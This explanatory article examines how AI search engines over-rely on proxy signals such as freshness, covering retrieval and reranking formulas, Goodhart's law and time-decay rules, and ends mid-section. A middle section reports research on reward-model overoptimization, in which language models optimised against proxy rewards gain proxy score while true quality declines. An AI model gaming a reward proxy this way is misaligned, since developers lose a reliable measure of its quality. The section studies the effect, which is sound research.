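# Proxy signals in AI search: how freshness and other surface cues displace relevance

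## How AI search ranks pages, and what relevance means

An AI search engine uses a language model to search the web and write an answer with links to its sources. Examples include ChatGPT with web search, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode. Like older search engines, they have to pick a handful of pages out of billions, and they cannot observe how useful a page will be to the person asking. They therefore rank pages by features that tend to go with usefulness, such as matching words, links from other websites, earlier users' clicks and a recent date. These features are called proxy signals, or proxies. Every search engine needs them, and they mostly help. They cause problems when a search engine over-relies on them, which means giving a proxy more weight than its real link to usefulness justifies. Freshness, meaning how recently a page appeared or changed, is a convenient proxy to test because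 an experimenter can alter a date and leave the rest of the page alone.

In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether publication dates change how language models judge relevance. They took pairs of passages that human judges had given the same grade for the same query, and asked a model which passage was more relevant. Then they put the date 1 January 1980 in front of the passage the model had chosen and 1 January 2025 in front of the other, and asked the same question again. The most susceptible of the four models switched to the passage with the later date in about a quarter of the pairs.

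Whether such a switch is a mistake depends on what relevance is, and on the query.

### Relevance as people grade it

Relevance is how well a page meets the need behind a query, and researchers measure it by asking people. The grades behind the experiment above come from TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, a long-running series of search evaluations at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track*, set out the scale for passages:

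| Grade | Meaning for a passage |
|---|---|
| 3, perfectly relevant | Dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer |
| 2, highly relevant | Has some answer, but unclear or hidden among other material |
| 1, related | Seems to be on the subject but does not answer the query |
| 0, irrelevant | Has nothing to do with the query |

The scale for whole documents is more lenient. When researchers reduce the grades to yes or no, a document with a 1 counts as relevant, while a passage needs at least a 2. Neither scale mentions dates. With only four grades, two passages graded 2 can still differ in quality. That cannot explain the switched choices, though, because the model was given the same two texts both times.

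Grades of this kind are too slow and expensive to run a search engine on. The 2021 collection held 138 million passages and 477 queries, and NIST, working within a budget, judged passages for 53 of the queries. In the earlier crowd exercise that supplied much of the training data, workers spent an average of 2.5 minutes on each annotation. Google's *How results are automatically generated* describes the search engine's task as sorting hundreds of billions of pages in a fraction of a second. Grades also go out of date. When the TREC organisers rebuilt their collection, they could find content for only 2.7 million of the original 3.2 million documents, and they warned that the old labels might no longer be right for some of the surviving pages.

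Ranking systems are trained and tested on human grades, but the live system uses whatever a computer can read from a page, a query or a log. The grade is itself a proxy, since the assessor is not the person who typed the query. Selecting by a proxy can also weaken its link to the goal, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

### From the question to the first list of pages

Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, describes an AI search engine as a chain of functions. Leaving out the terms for the user, the engine and chance, the chain is:

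$$A = g_{\text{act}}(q,t), \quad R = g_{\text{ret}}(q,W_t), \quad \pi(R) = g_{\text{rank}}(q,R,t), \quad (Y,C) = g_{\text{gen}}(q,\pi(R)_{1:k},t)$$

Here $q$ is the query, $t$ is the moment of asking, and $W_t$ is the web at that moment. $A$ is 1 if the engine searches and 0 if it answers from memory. $R$ is the set of retrieved pages, and $\pi(R)$ is those pages in ranked order. $Y$ and $C$ are the answer and its citations, which the model writes from the top $k$ items. Publishers generally cannot see the full set $R$ or the ranking scores, so any account of how a commercial engine retrieves and ranks pages is partly a reconstruction.

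Time can affect an AI search from the start. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and it then rewrites the question into one or more searches. In OpenAI's example, a biotech researcher asks for the latest on drugs that target CCR8, a protein of interest in cancer treatment. ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after reading the results, for "CHS-114 conference 2025". The researcher gave no year, and although adding one is reasonable here because they asked for the latest, the year becomes a search term like any other.

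How often engines add a year to their search queries varies widely. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about US home internet to the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini through their programming interfaces and recorded the searches. ChatGPT's model wrote about four short keyword queries per question and added the current year to 23% of them. Gemini's wrote about three, closer to the original wording, and added a year to 2%. These were small models answering commercial questions, and prices and offers change, so adding a year was not necessarily a mistake. The results do show that a date preference can enter the search before the engine has looked at any pages. Google calls generating these extra searches "query fan-out". For a question about a lawn full of weeds, its example searches include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals",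 and none includes a year.

Next comes first-stage retrieval, the fast step that picks a few hundred candidates from the index. One standard method is BM25, which scores a page $D$ by the query words it contains:

$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{w \in Q} \text{IDF}(w)\cdot\frac{f(w,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(w,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|D|/L\right)}$$

Here $f(w,D)$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs on the page, $|D|$ is the page's length, $L$ is the average length, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score, and matches on long pages count for less. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. For a word found in $n$ of $N$ pages, it is $\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}\right)$. Suppose an index holds 100 million passages, of which 1,000 contain "CCR8" and 10 million contain "2025". The protein then has a weight of 11.5 and the year a weight of 2.3,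 so the subject dominates, as it should. But among candidates that all contain "CCR8" equally often, the year can decide the order, and an older review that explains the drugs better but doesn't mention "2025" misses those points.

BM25 only matches words, so it treats "laptop" and "notebook computer" as unrelated terms, an example from *Forgotten History or Test-of-Time?* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026). Embedding similarity is the usual remedy. A neural network turns the query and each passage into vectors, lists of numbers that lie close together when the texts have similar meanings, and the engine compares their directions by the cosine $\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{q}\|\,\|\mathbf{d}\|}$. A year in the query or the passage can shift these vectors too, but the size of the effect can't be calculated from a formula as it can with BM25. In ChatGPT's lists, Chen and Koudas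 found that rank correlated more with embedding similarity (0.20) than with BM25 (0.08). Both correlations are low, so most of the order evidently comes from signals that outsiders do not see.

An engine that sends several searches must also merge their results. *SAGEO Arena* (2026), a research test bed that reproduces a whole AI search engine, combines rankings by reciprocal rank fusion, in which an item earns $1/(c+\text{rank})$ from each list, with $c$ often set at 60. An item ranked third on two lists gets 2/63, nearly twice the 1/61 of an item ranked first on one list and missing from the other. If several rewritten searches include the same year, a page with that year in its title can earn a score from each search's list.

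Boosts and filters are cruder. A boost raises the score of pages with some property, though pages without it can still rank higher for other reasons, while a filter removes pages entirely. Zhao and colleagues describe retrieval systems that separate the soft matching of meaning from hard constraints such as time and document type. If the crawler misreads a page's date, a date filter can remove that page however well it answers the question.

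### Reranking, and how to compare two rankings

A reranker is a slower model that reorders the candidates. Perplexity says the early stages of its system use word-match and embedding scores for speed, and cross-encoders make the final selection (quoted by Bratseth on the blog of Vespa, a search-software company). A cross-encoder reads the query and one passage together and scores the pair. If the passage includes a date line, the date is part of what the model scores.

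General-purpose language models can also do this job from a written instruction. In listwise reranking, the model receives a numbered batch of passages and returns the numbers in order of relevance. A hundred passages rarely fit comfortably into one prompt, so the system reranks them in overlapping windows, typically starting from the bottom of the list. With a window of ten and a step of five, the model first orders places 91 to 100, then 86 to 95, and so on through 19 windows to the top. A passage that ranks in the upper half of its window each time moves into the next one, and can climb from place 100 to the first ten. Even a slight preference for new dates can therefore move a passage far up the list, because it can affect the order in every window.

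Pairwise reranking shows the model two passages at a time and asks which is better. Fang and colleagues treat it as listwise reranking with a window of two. The method shows the effect of a single cue very clearly, but comparing every pair among 100 passages takes 4,950 model calls.

Researchers often use Kendall's tau to measure how much a cue has changed a whole ranking. Tau is the number of pairs of items that keep their order minus the number that reverse, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, four pages ranked A, B, C, D form six pairs. If a new date on D changes the order to D, A, B, C, three pairs keep their order (A–B, A–C, B–C) and three reverse (A–D, B–D, C–D), so tau is (3 − 3)/6 = 0. Identical rankings give 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and swapping two neighbours among these four pages gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

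That last value is the same whether the neighbours stand first and second or third and fourth, although the difference matters to a reader who opens only the top result. Tau also measures only how much the order changed, so another measure is needed to tell whether newer pages rose. Tau values need a baseline as well, because rankings can vary even when the prompt doesn't. When Chen and Koudas gave ChatGPT's model the same product profiles twice in identical prompts, the two rankings agreed with a tau of only 0.75, so roughly one pair in eight switched order.

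### What the model reads and cites

The top of the reranked list goes to the language model that writes the answer, usually as excerpts, because the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) is limited. Retrieving more pages earlier may therefore not improve the answer. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) cites an evaluation by Medrano and colleagues in which running several searches brought in more relevant material, but reranking and the context limit could then erase the gain.

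The model receives search results along with an instruction on how to use them. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) includes an instruction template that researchers use to imitate such engines. It requires an accurate and concise answer based only on the supplied results, with a citation directly after every sentence. The template has no rule for choosing between two results that support the same sentence equally well, so a date, a familiar name or a place near the top of the list could decide the choice.

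Most of the selection, however, happens before the model writes its answer. In Chen and Koudas's measurements, ChatGPT's model consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited 3. All 22,315 links it cited came from its own searches. It cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first in its list and 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. A writing model that ignored dates could still produce a list of very recent sources if the searches included the year or the ranking boosted newer pages.

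### When a newer date is evidence

Someone who asks for a company's share price needs today's figure. Even if a passage with last month's price is well written and entirely on the subject, it does not contain the exact answer, so a sensible assessor would not give it a 3. Freshness is part of relevance for time-sensitive queries like this one.

For a question about the causes of the First World War, a book's publication date is slightly useful before anyone reads the book, because a newer one may draw on archives that an older one could not. A reranker, however, has access to the text. Once it has processed two accounts that answer the question equally well, the date adds almost nothing, and a firm preference for the newer account is a recency bias, meaning a preference for newer-looking items that remains when content and relevance are equal.

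Search companies have long worked with this distinction. Google (2011) announced a ranking change that applied different degrees of freshness to different queries, explaining that a week-old result may be recent for a television show but too old for breaking news. The change affected roughly 35 percent of searches, which is not necessarily the share that are time-sensitive. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, lists the kinds of query involved: recent events, regularly recurring events such as elections and sports fixtures, and frequently updated subjects such as products. Google still says in its public explanation of its rankings that freshness counts for more in current news than in dictionary definitions.

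Many queries are only partly time-sensitive. Advice on treating a weedy lawn stays useful for decades, unless a regulator has since banned the herbicide it recommends. A search engine has to estimate from a few words how quickly the right answer goes out of date, and it can overestimate or underestimate.

In their experiment with the two dates, Fang and colleagues did not separate time-sensitive queries from the other judged queries in the TREC collection. If a question is about current prices, the model has a good reason to drop a passage marked as 45 years old, and the human grade no longer applies because the assessor assigned it without that date. Dropping the passage because of its date is an error if the question is about a settled fact. Their overall rate combines both cases, and they do not report the proportion of each.

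## Goodhart's law: why choosing by a proxy loses the goal

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its best-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This happens for several reasons, which neither quotation covers.

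*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind the law. In its model, a regulator cannot observe the true goal, $G$, and so accepts only the options whose proxy, $M$, is above a threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising $M$ breaks its statistical relationship with $G$. In search, the options are pages, $G$ is relevance and $M$ is the ranking score.

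The regressional mechanism operates whenever the proxy is noisy. A page can score high because it is relevant, or because its author happened to word a heading the way the user worded the query. The top-scoring pages have usually benefited from both, so on average they are less relevant than their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact proxy.

In the extremal mechanism, the relationship between proxy and goal holds over the ordinary range but fails at the extremes. Among ordinary pages, a recent change often means that somebody maintains the page. But a page that changed ten seconds ago probably contains a clock or a visitor counter, so an engine that favours the very latest changes will return many such pages. The relationship may fail because it was always too simple a summary, or because the world behaves differently at the extremes. Manheim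 and Garrabrant illustrate the second case with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows.

Causal Goodhart effects come from the regulator's own intervention. Suppose the editors of an online encyclopedia notice that recently edited articles tend to be more accurate, so they re-save the entire archive, with no intent to deceive anyone. Every article now has today's date, but none is more accurate, because careful editing had produced both the accuracy and the recent dates, and re-saving changed only the dates.

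The adversarial mechanism involves other people with their own goals. If an engine favours recent dates, a publisher who wants visitors can change the date without changing the text. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a story, possibly a legend, in which the authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and some people started breeding them.

These mechanisms often occur together. The regressional one is the easiest to isolate, because it follows from simple arithmetic.

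### Choosing the best of 100 pages

Write the ranking score as relevance plus an error:

$$M = G + \xi$$

Suppose an engine has 100 candidate pages and shows the one with the highest $M$. Relevance $G$ and the error $\xi$ are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution. The average page therefore has $G = 0$, and relevance is measured in standard deviations.

If the engine could observe $G$, it would choose the page with the highest $G$. The target is therefore an average $G$ of 2.51, which is the average largest value in 100 draws from a standard normal distribution.

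The engine sees only $M$. Variances of independent quantities add, so $M$ has variance $1 + 1 = 2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The highest of the 100 scores is therefore $2.51 \times 1.41 \approx 3.55$ on average. To find out how much of this is relevance, one can use a standard formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, apply to the same problem. With both means at zero, it reads:

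$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = m \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(G)+\text{Var}(\xi)}$$

Here the fraction is one half. This also follows from symmetry, since relevance and error have the same distribution and so contribute equally, on average, to any given total. The chosen page has an expected relevance of $3.55/2 \approx 1.77$, and error accounts for the other half of its score on average.

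With an error of standard deviation 3, the variance of $M$ is $1 + 9 = 10$ and its standard deviation is 3.16. The top score rises to $2.51 \times 3.16 \approx 7.93$, more than twice the top score of the less noisy engine. Relevance accounts for only a tenth of that score, or 0.79, which is less than half the relevance of the less noisy engine's top page.

The same steps work for lists of other lengths:

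| Candidates | Truly best page | Chosen page, error 1 | Chosen page, error 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.03 |

A longer list still helps in this model, since expected relevance rises down every column. But the shortfall also grows, from 0.45 for ten candidates to 0.95 for a thousand when the error is 1. Knowing the size of the error doesn't fix this. The engine could halve every score to get estimates that are right on average, but the pages would stay in the same order, so it would still choose the same page.

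### When very large errors are common

Goodhart's law is fairly mild under normal distributions, because huge errors are extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines other kinds of error. It keeps $M = G + \xi$, mostly with $\xi$ independent of $G$, and calculates the correlation between $M$ and $G$ among only the options with the highest $M$. The paper calls Goodhart's law weak if that correlation falls to about zero, so that raising $M$ further is useless, and strong if it turns negative, so that raising $M$ further does harm.

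For normally distributed errors, they prove that the correlation goes to zero extremely slowly. In the example with an error of 1, the correlation is 0.71 across all pages, about 0.30 among the top 1 percent, and about 0.22 among the top one in 10,000.

If errors follow a power law, their probability density falls in proportion to $x^{-\beta}$. This gives the distribution a heavy tail, so very large errors are uncommon but far more common than under a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation can then become negative. For example, suppose relevance runs from 0 to 1, $\beta$ is 3.5, and the engine accepts only pages that score at least 3. A perfectly relevant page needs an error of at least 2, and an irrelevant page needs at least 3. Under this power law, errors above a threshold exceed it by an average of two thirds of the threshold. Accepted relevant pages therefore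 score $3 + 1.33 = 4.33$ on average, and accepted irrelevant pages score $3 + 2 = 5$, so a higher score among accepted pages is a sign of lower relevance.

The result depends on how the average excess changes with the height of the bar. If errors are exponentially distributed, the average excess is the same at any height, so the correlation is exactly zero once the threshold is high enough. If errors are normally distributed, the average excess shrinks as the bar rises, so relevant pages, which have a lower bar to clear, exceed it by more on average.

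In the power-law example, a relevant page is still about 2.8 times as likely as an irrelevant one to reach the threshold of 3. At a threshold of 30, the ratio falls to about 1.09, so the engine does little better than choosing at random. This is why, in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's plots for this kind of case, average $G$ first improves as selection gets stricter and then drops back towards its starting level.

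For a bounded goal and power-law errors, by one estimate, selection can become counterproductive when the selected fraction falls below about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$, where $\rho$ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal. Even with a correlation of 0.99, selecting less than the top 14 percent can be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. An engine that keeps ten pages out of several hundred is more selective than the top 14 percent. The estimate doesn't apply to all heavy-tailed distributions. If relevance has a heavier tail than the error, the proxy becomes an excellent guide at the top. And in one case where the error had the heavier tail, the correlation turned negative only at a selection of about one option in four million. Outsiders cannot check which case applies to commercial engines because they cannot see the engines' scores.

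Search may well also violate the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. A mass-produced page with a new date and every likely keyword can have a very large error because it is bad. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which the errors average zero at every level of $G$ but have the heaviest tails where $G$ is lowest. Ever stricter selection then makes the expected goal infinitely bad. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises the law without assuming independence.

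El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose user gradually comes to like whatever it has already shown. Its designers choose among 100,000 versions by predicted satisfaction, but they underestimate how much the user's taste will drift. Predicted and true satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest predicted satisfaction, 61,099, had a true value of 986, while another version would have reached 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple model isn't compelling evidence about real systems. It does show that the option ranked highest by a proxy can be a very poor choice even when the proxy and the goal have an overall correlation of 0.8.

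### Measurements on reward models

The best measurements of how proxies fail as selection increases come from training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the proxy for human judgement is a reward model, a second model that learns to predict people's preferences from their comparisons of pairs of answers. Training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

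Gao and colleagues set out to measure how far developers can optimise against a proxy before real quality declines. Human judges would have had to make a very large number of comparisons, so the researchers replaced them with a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels, and tracked the gold score while optimising against the proxies.

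One of their two methods was best-of-$n$ sampling, also known as reranking. The language model writes $n$ answers, and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score, just as the engine above kept one page out of 100. As $n$ grew, the gold score rose and later fell, even though the proxy score continued to climb. The curve that fitted was:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}, \qquad \text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

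$R$ is the gain in gold score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the original distribution. It grows slowly, from 3.6 at $n = 100$ to 10 at $n = 60{,}000$. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the gain falls to zero. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it held when they tested it up to 60,000. The other method, reinforcement learning, gave a similar curve with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. Larger proxies and more training comparisons led to better gold scores.

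The normal model of the 100 pages can't produce this decline, because in that model a higher $M$ always means a higher expected $G$. Gao and colleagues concluded that noise of that kind could not be the whole explanation, and they attributed most of the decline to the extremal mechanism. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and they had seen excessively long answers in other experiments. They did not test the mechanisms separately, so the attribution is their interpretation of the curve.

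Heavy-tailed errors could also produce a decline. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving far from its original behaviour, measured by KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this penalty can fail if the reward errors are heavy-tailed. A language model could give an answer with a mistaken reward of 1,000 once in a thousand attempts. That adds 1 to its average reward and hardly changes its behaviour, so the penalty is small. In the limit, the average reward grows without bound while the answers are no better than the original model's. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty lets quality grow without bound.

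Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. The rewards mostly looked normally distributed, with one ambiguous result on random text, and a search for inputs with extreme rewards found none large enough to cause the failure they had proved possible. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs. They favor dependence as the explanation for the decline Gao and colleagues found, meaning that the answers with the largest errors also tend to be bad.

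Choosing by a proxy can fail when the proxy's errors depend on quality, even if those errors average zero at every level of quality and have no heavy tail. In one such example, only middling options have any error. An extreme score then almost always belongs to a middling option with a large error, and stricter selection just finds more of these.

Later work has found similar curves for other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train a language model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and adding a length correction to the training objective did not remove the decline.

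Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data, a question Gao and colleagues had left open. With $C$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on the KL divergence, they derive a gain that grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\ln C, K)}$. Optimising beyond $K \approx \ln C$ adds no further gain and risks a decline. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 raises the maximum gain by only about 15 percent. In their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, the square-root form fitted the peak gains very well, although a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy.

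All three experimental papers use a model as the gold standard. Aouad and colleagues use one with 70 billion parameters and leave human preferences to future work. The curves therefore show how a proxy drifts from the model that supplied or checked its labels, but not the further gap between what a labeller picks and what a person needs. Gao and colleagues name this omission as the main limitation of their design. The evidence makes a rise followed by a fall plausible for search, but does not estimate where a commercial ranker would peak.

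### Shortcut learning

The calculations above take the proxy's errors as given. One source of such errors is shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses this term for decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under different conditions. The paper describes a neural network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine this with the hospital's pneumonia rate, while learning little about pneumonia itself.

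Shortcuts like this are hard to notice because the hospital was a useful predictor in the training data. Developers usually test a network on examples drawn at random from the same collection as the training examples, so the shortcut works in the test too. It shows up only when the test data differ systematically, as when a network that has learned to detect grass misses a cow photographed on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues add that much larger datasets do not eliminate shortcuts, because those datasets also contain systematic biases.

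A ranker could learn a date preference in the same way. If its training queries are mostly about news and products, newer pages will have higher relevance grades, and a rule that favours new dates will pass any test on similar queries. The rule fails on a question about the causes of the First World War. This is a plausible origin for the recency bias that Fang and colleagues measured, but their experiment tested how the models respond to dates and could not show where the bias came from. A swap test detects such a rule by changing one cue and leaving the text alone, which breaks the usual link between the cue and the content.

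### Three routes to failure

A proxy such as freshness can displace relevance by three routes, and each calls for different evidence.

Over-reliance on a proxy is a fault in the ranker's weights, and shortcut learning is one cause. Over-reliance can affect a choice between just two pages, so a swap test can measure it.

Picking the top-ranked pages does the most harm when the list is long. Even a ranker with the best possible weights makes errors, and taking the top of the list selects pages that it happened to score much too high. To detect this, researchers have to compare the scores of top-ranked pages with independent human grades and see whether the gap widens as the list gets longer.

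Adaptation happens outside the engine, when publishers change their pages to suit the ranker. It is the only route that needs an adversary, though the publisher may mean no harm. Evidence for it has to come from comparing pages before and after publishers learn what the engine rewards.

The routes can add to each other. In the earlier example of 100 pages, the error had a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the ranker adds a freshness bonus that also has a standard deviation of 1 across pages, for a question where the date carries no information. The total error variance rises from 1 to 2, and the expected relevance of the chosen page falls from 1.77 to $2.51/\sqrt{3} \approx 1.45$. Over-reliance on freshness adds the extra error, and selection turns it into a worse top result. If publishers then learn about the bonus, dates become less informative, including for the time-sensitive queries where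 they used to help.

A fixed model's over-reliance on a proxy is an example of Goodhart's law only in a loose sense. Goodhart described a regularity that collapses because someone puts pressure on it. When Fang and colleagues swapped the dates on two passages, the link between dates and relevance on the web stayed the same. The model gave the date more weight than it deserved, and would have done so even if nobody had ever used the model to rank anything. The law applies strictly once an engine selects pages by that model's scores, or once publishers respond to them. It arguably applies earlier, because training also optimises against a proxy, namely performance on a finite set of examples. El-Mhamdi and Hoang count overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones, as an instance of the law. On that view, a learned shortcut is a Goodhart effect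 of training, even if the finished model never changes.

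## Freshness built into the ranking formula

A ranker can learn a preference for newer pages from its training data without anyone intending it. Many search systems also have this preference by design, in the form of a rule that raises the scores of newer pages. When such a rule is public, anyone can calculate how much less relevant a newer page can be and still rank above an older one.

Engineers have a good reason to write these rules, because links and clicks take time to accumulate. A page about an earthquake that struck an hour ago has almost none, however good it is. In *Time is of the Essence*, a study from Yahoo, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2010) point out that waiting for clicks doesn't help, since users can click on a new page only after the engine has shown it to them. A freshness boost makes up for the missing evidence, but it can easily promote new pages that don't deserve links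 as well. The same researchers counted about 1.07 million web addresses in Twitter posts over five hours in September 2009. They dropped every address that one user had posted more than twice and every address that only one user had posted, which left 5.9 percent. Most of the discarded addresses that they checked by hand were undesirable.

### A prior that decays with age

Li and Croft, in *Time-Based Language Models* (2003), built age into a standard retrieval formula. The language models of the title are much simpler than today's. Each is a list of word probabilities for one document, which the system uses to estimate how likely that document is to "generate" the query:

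$$p(d \mid q) \propto p(q \mid d)\,p(d), \qquad p(q \mid d) = \prod_{w} P(w \mid M_d)^{q_w}$$

Here $M_d$ is the model of document $d$, and $q_w$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in the query. The last factor, $p(d)$, is the prior, meaning the probability the system gives a document before it considers the query. Most earlier systems gave every document the same prior, so it had no effect on the order. Li and Croft replaced it with one that decays exponentially with age:

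$$p(d) = \lambda e^{-\lambda (T_C - T_d)}$$

$T_d$ is the document's date, $T_C$ is the latest date in the collection, and $\lambda$ is the decay rate. An older document ties with a newer one only if it is $e^{\lambda \Delta}$ times as likely to generate the query, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their ages.

The strength of the prior depends on $\lambda$ and its unit. With a decay of 0.01 a day, a page one year older must be $e^{3.65} \approx 38$ times as likely to generate the query to rank equally with the newer page. It would have to use each word about six times as often as the newer page for a two-word query, and about twice as often for a five-word query. The prior therefore matters most for short queries, which provide less textual evidence to offset it.

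Li and Croft measured age in months, however, and their best value for this formula was 0.01 per month. At that rate, a page one year older needs a likelihood only 1.13 times as high to rank equally. A developer who copied the number but measured age in days would get a decay about 30 times as fast.

Their results also favour a light touch. From 100 TREC queries, they picked out by hand 36 whose relevant documents were concentrated in the recent past. They used 20 of these to choose $\lambda$ and the other 16 as a test. The measure was average precision, which is higher when relevant documents come near the top of the list:

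| Method | Average precision, 16 test queries |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.1582 |
| Text with the decaying prior | 0.1644 |
| Weighted mix of text rank and date rank | 0.1590 |
| Top 100 results re-sorted by date alone | 0.1552 |
| Top 500 results re-sorted by date alone | 0.1184 |

Li and Croft selected queries that favour recent documents. On these queries, the prior improved the score by about 4 percent, but sorting the top 500 results by date cut it by a quarter. With a second retrieval method, the prior's gain was smaller (0.1557 to 0.1577), and the weighted mix scored higher (0.1611). Sixteen queries are too few to settle which of these approaches is best, but sorting by date alone caused a large loss with both retrieval methods.

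They tested the prior only on recency queries and left automatic detection of such queries to future work. Among the TREC queries they examined, the most common kind had relevant documents spread fairly evenly over time. For others, the relevant documents came mostly from a particular past period. Their example is "star wars", for which most of the relevant documents could date from the Reagan era. A prior that favours recent dates would rank those documents lower.

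With an exponential curve, only the gap between two pages' dates affects how they compare. A one-year gap lowers the older page's relative score by the same factor whether the pages are new or decades old, so the passage of time alone never changes their order. Other curves don't have this property. *Cognitive Temporal Document Priors* (2013) tested functions that psychologists use to describe how memories fade, and many of them improved retrieval too, so the benefit evidently doesn't depend on the exponential shape.

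### Adding a bonus or multiplying by a factor

Developers who use embedding similarity usually combine it with age more directly. One common rule adds a bonus that decays by 1 percent an hour:

$$\text{score} = \text{similarity} + 0.99^{\,\text{hours}}$$

A page that is 10 hours old and has a similarity of 0.55 gets a freshness bonus of 0.90, so it scores $0.55 + 0.90 = 1.45$. A page that is 30 days old and has a similarity of 0.90 scores only about 0.90, because its bonus has shrunk to less than 0.001. The newer page ranks higher, although the older one matches the query far better.

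If the system instead multiplies similarity by a factor that halves every year, the newer page scores 0.55 and the older one 0.85, which reverses the order. It would be easy to conclude that multiplying is safer than adding, but the two rules also differ in their speed of decay. A bonus of $0.99^{\text{hours}}$ halves every 69 hours. Trying both speeds with both rules separates the effects:

| Rule | 10 hours old, similarity 0.55 | 30 days old, similarity 0.90 |
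|---|---|---|
| Add, halving every 69 hours | **1.45** | 0.90 |
| Multiply, halving every 69 hours | **0.50** | 0.0006 |
| Add, halving every year | 1.55 | **1.84** |
| Multiply, halving every year | 0.55 | **0.85** |

In this example, the speed of decay determines which page ranks first. Whether freshness is added or multiplied matters in more extreme cases. Adding gives a page published this minute a bonus of 1 even if its similarity is zero, so an irrelevant page can beat the score of 0.90, whereas multiplying keeps that page at zero. But fast multiplicative decay practically removes old pages from the results, while an additive bonus never reduces their similarity scores. With multiplication, the 30-day-old page would need about 1,250 times the similarity of the 10-hour-old one to tie with it.

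Adding the freshness bonus to similarity also makes the order depend on when someone searches. The newer page in the example ranks above the better match until it is about 104 hours old. In a page's first few hours, the bonus can outweigh almost any difference in similarity. At 104 hours it can offset a gap of only about 0.35, and after a few weeks it has almost no effect. A developer who tests the rule on documents that are all several months old would therefore miss the problem.

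LangChain, a widely used software library for building applications on language models, includes this additive rule. DataStax's code reference page, *langchain.retrievers.time_weighted_retriever.TimeWeightedVectorStoreRetriever*, lists a default decay rate of 0.01, the value used in the example above. But LangChain's *How to use a time-weighted vector store retriever* explains that the rule counts the hours since the system last accessed a document, not since its creation. If somebody had retrieved the 30-day-old page 10 hours ago, it would score $0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80$ and rank first.

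With that clock, the rule favors recently used documents. This makes sense for a chatbot's memory of past conversations, where recent subjects are likely to come up again. In a document search, it can rank older documents above newer ones, the opposite of what "time-weighted" suggests. Suppose a company adds a new price list to its collection and nobody retrieves it for three days, while somebody retrieved the old list an hour ago. If both have a similarity of 0.60, the old list scores 1.59 and the new one 1.08. Each retrieval also resets the old list's clock, which makes the next retrieval more likely.

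According to LangChain, setting the decay rate to exactly 0 or exactly 1 switches off the time weighting. At 0 every document keeps the full freshness bonus forever, and at 1 every document loses it, so either way similarity alone decides the order.

### Scores normalised inside time windows

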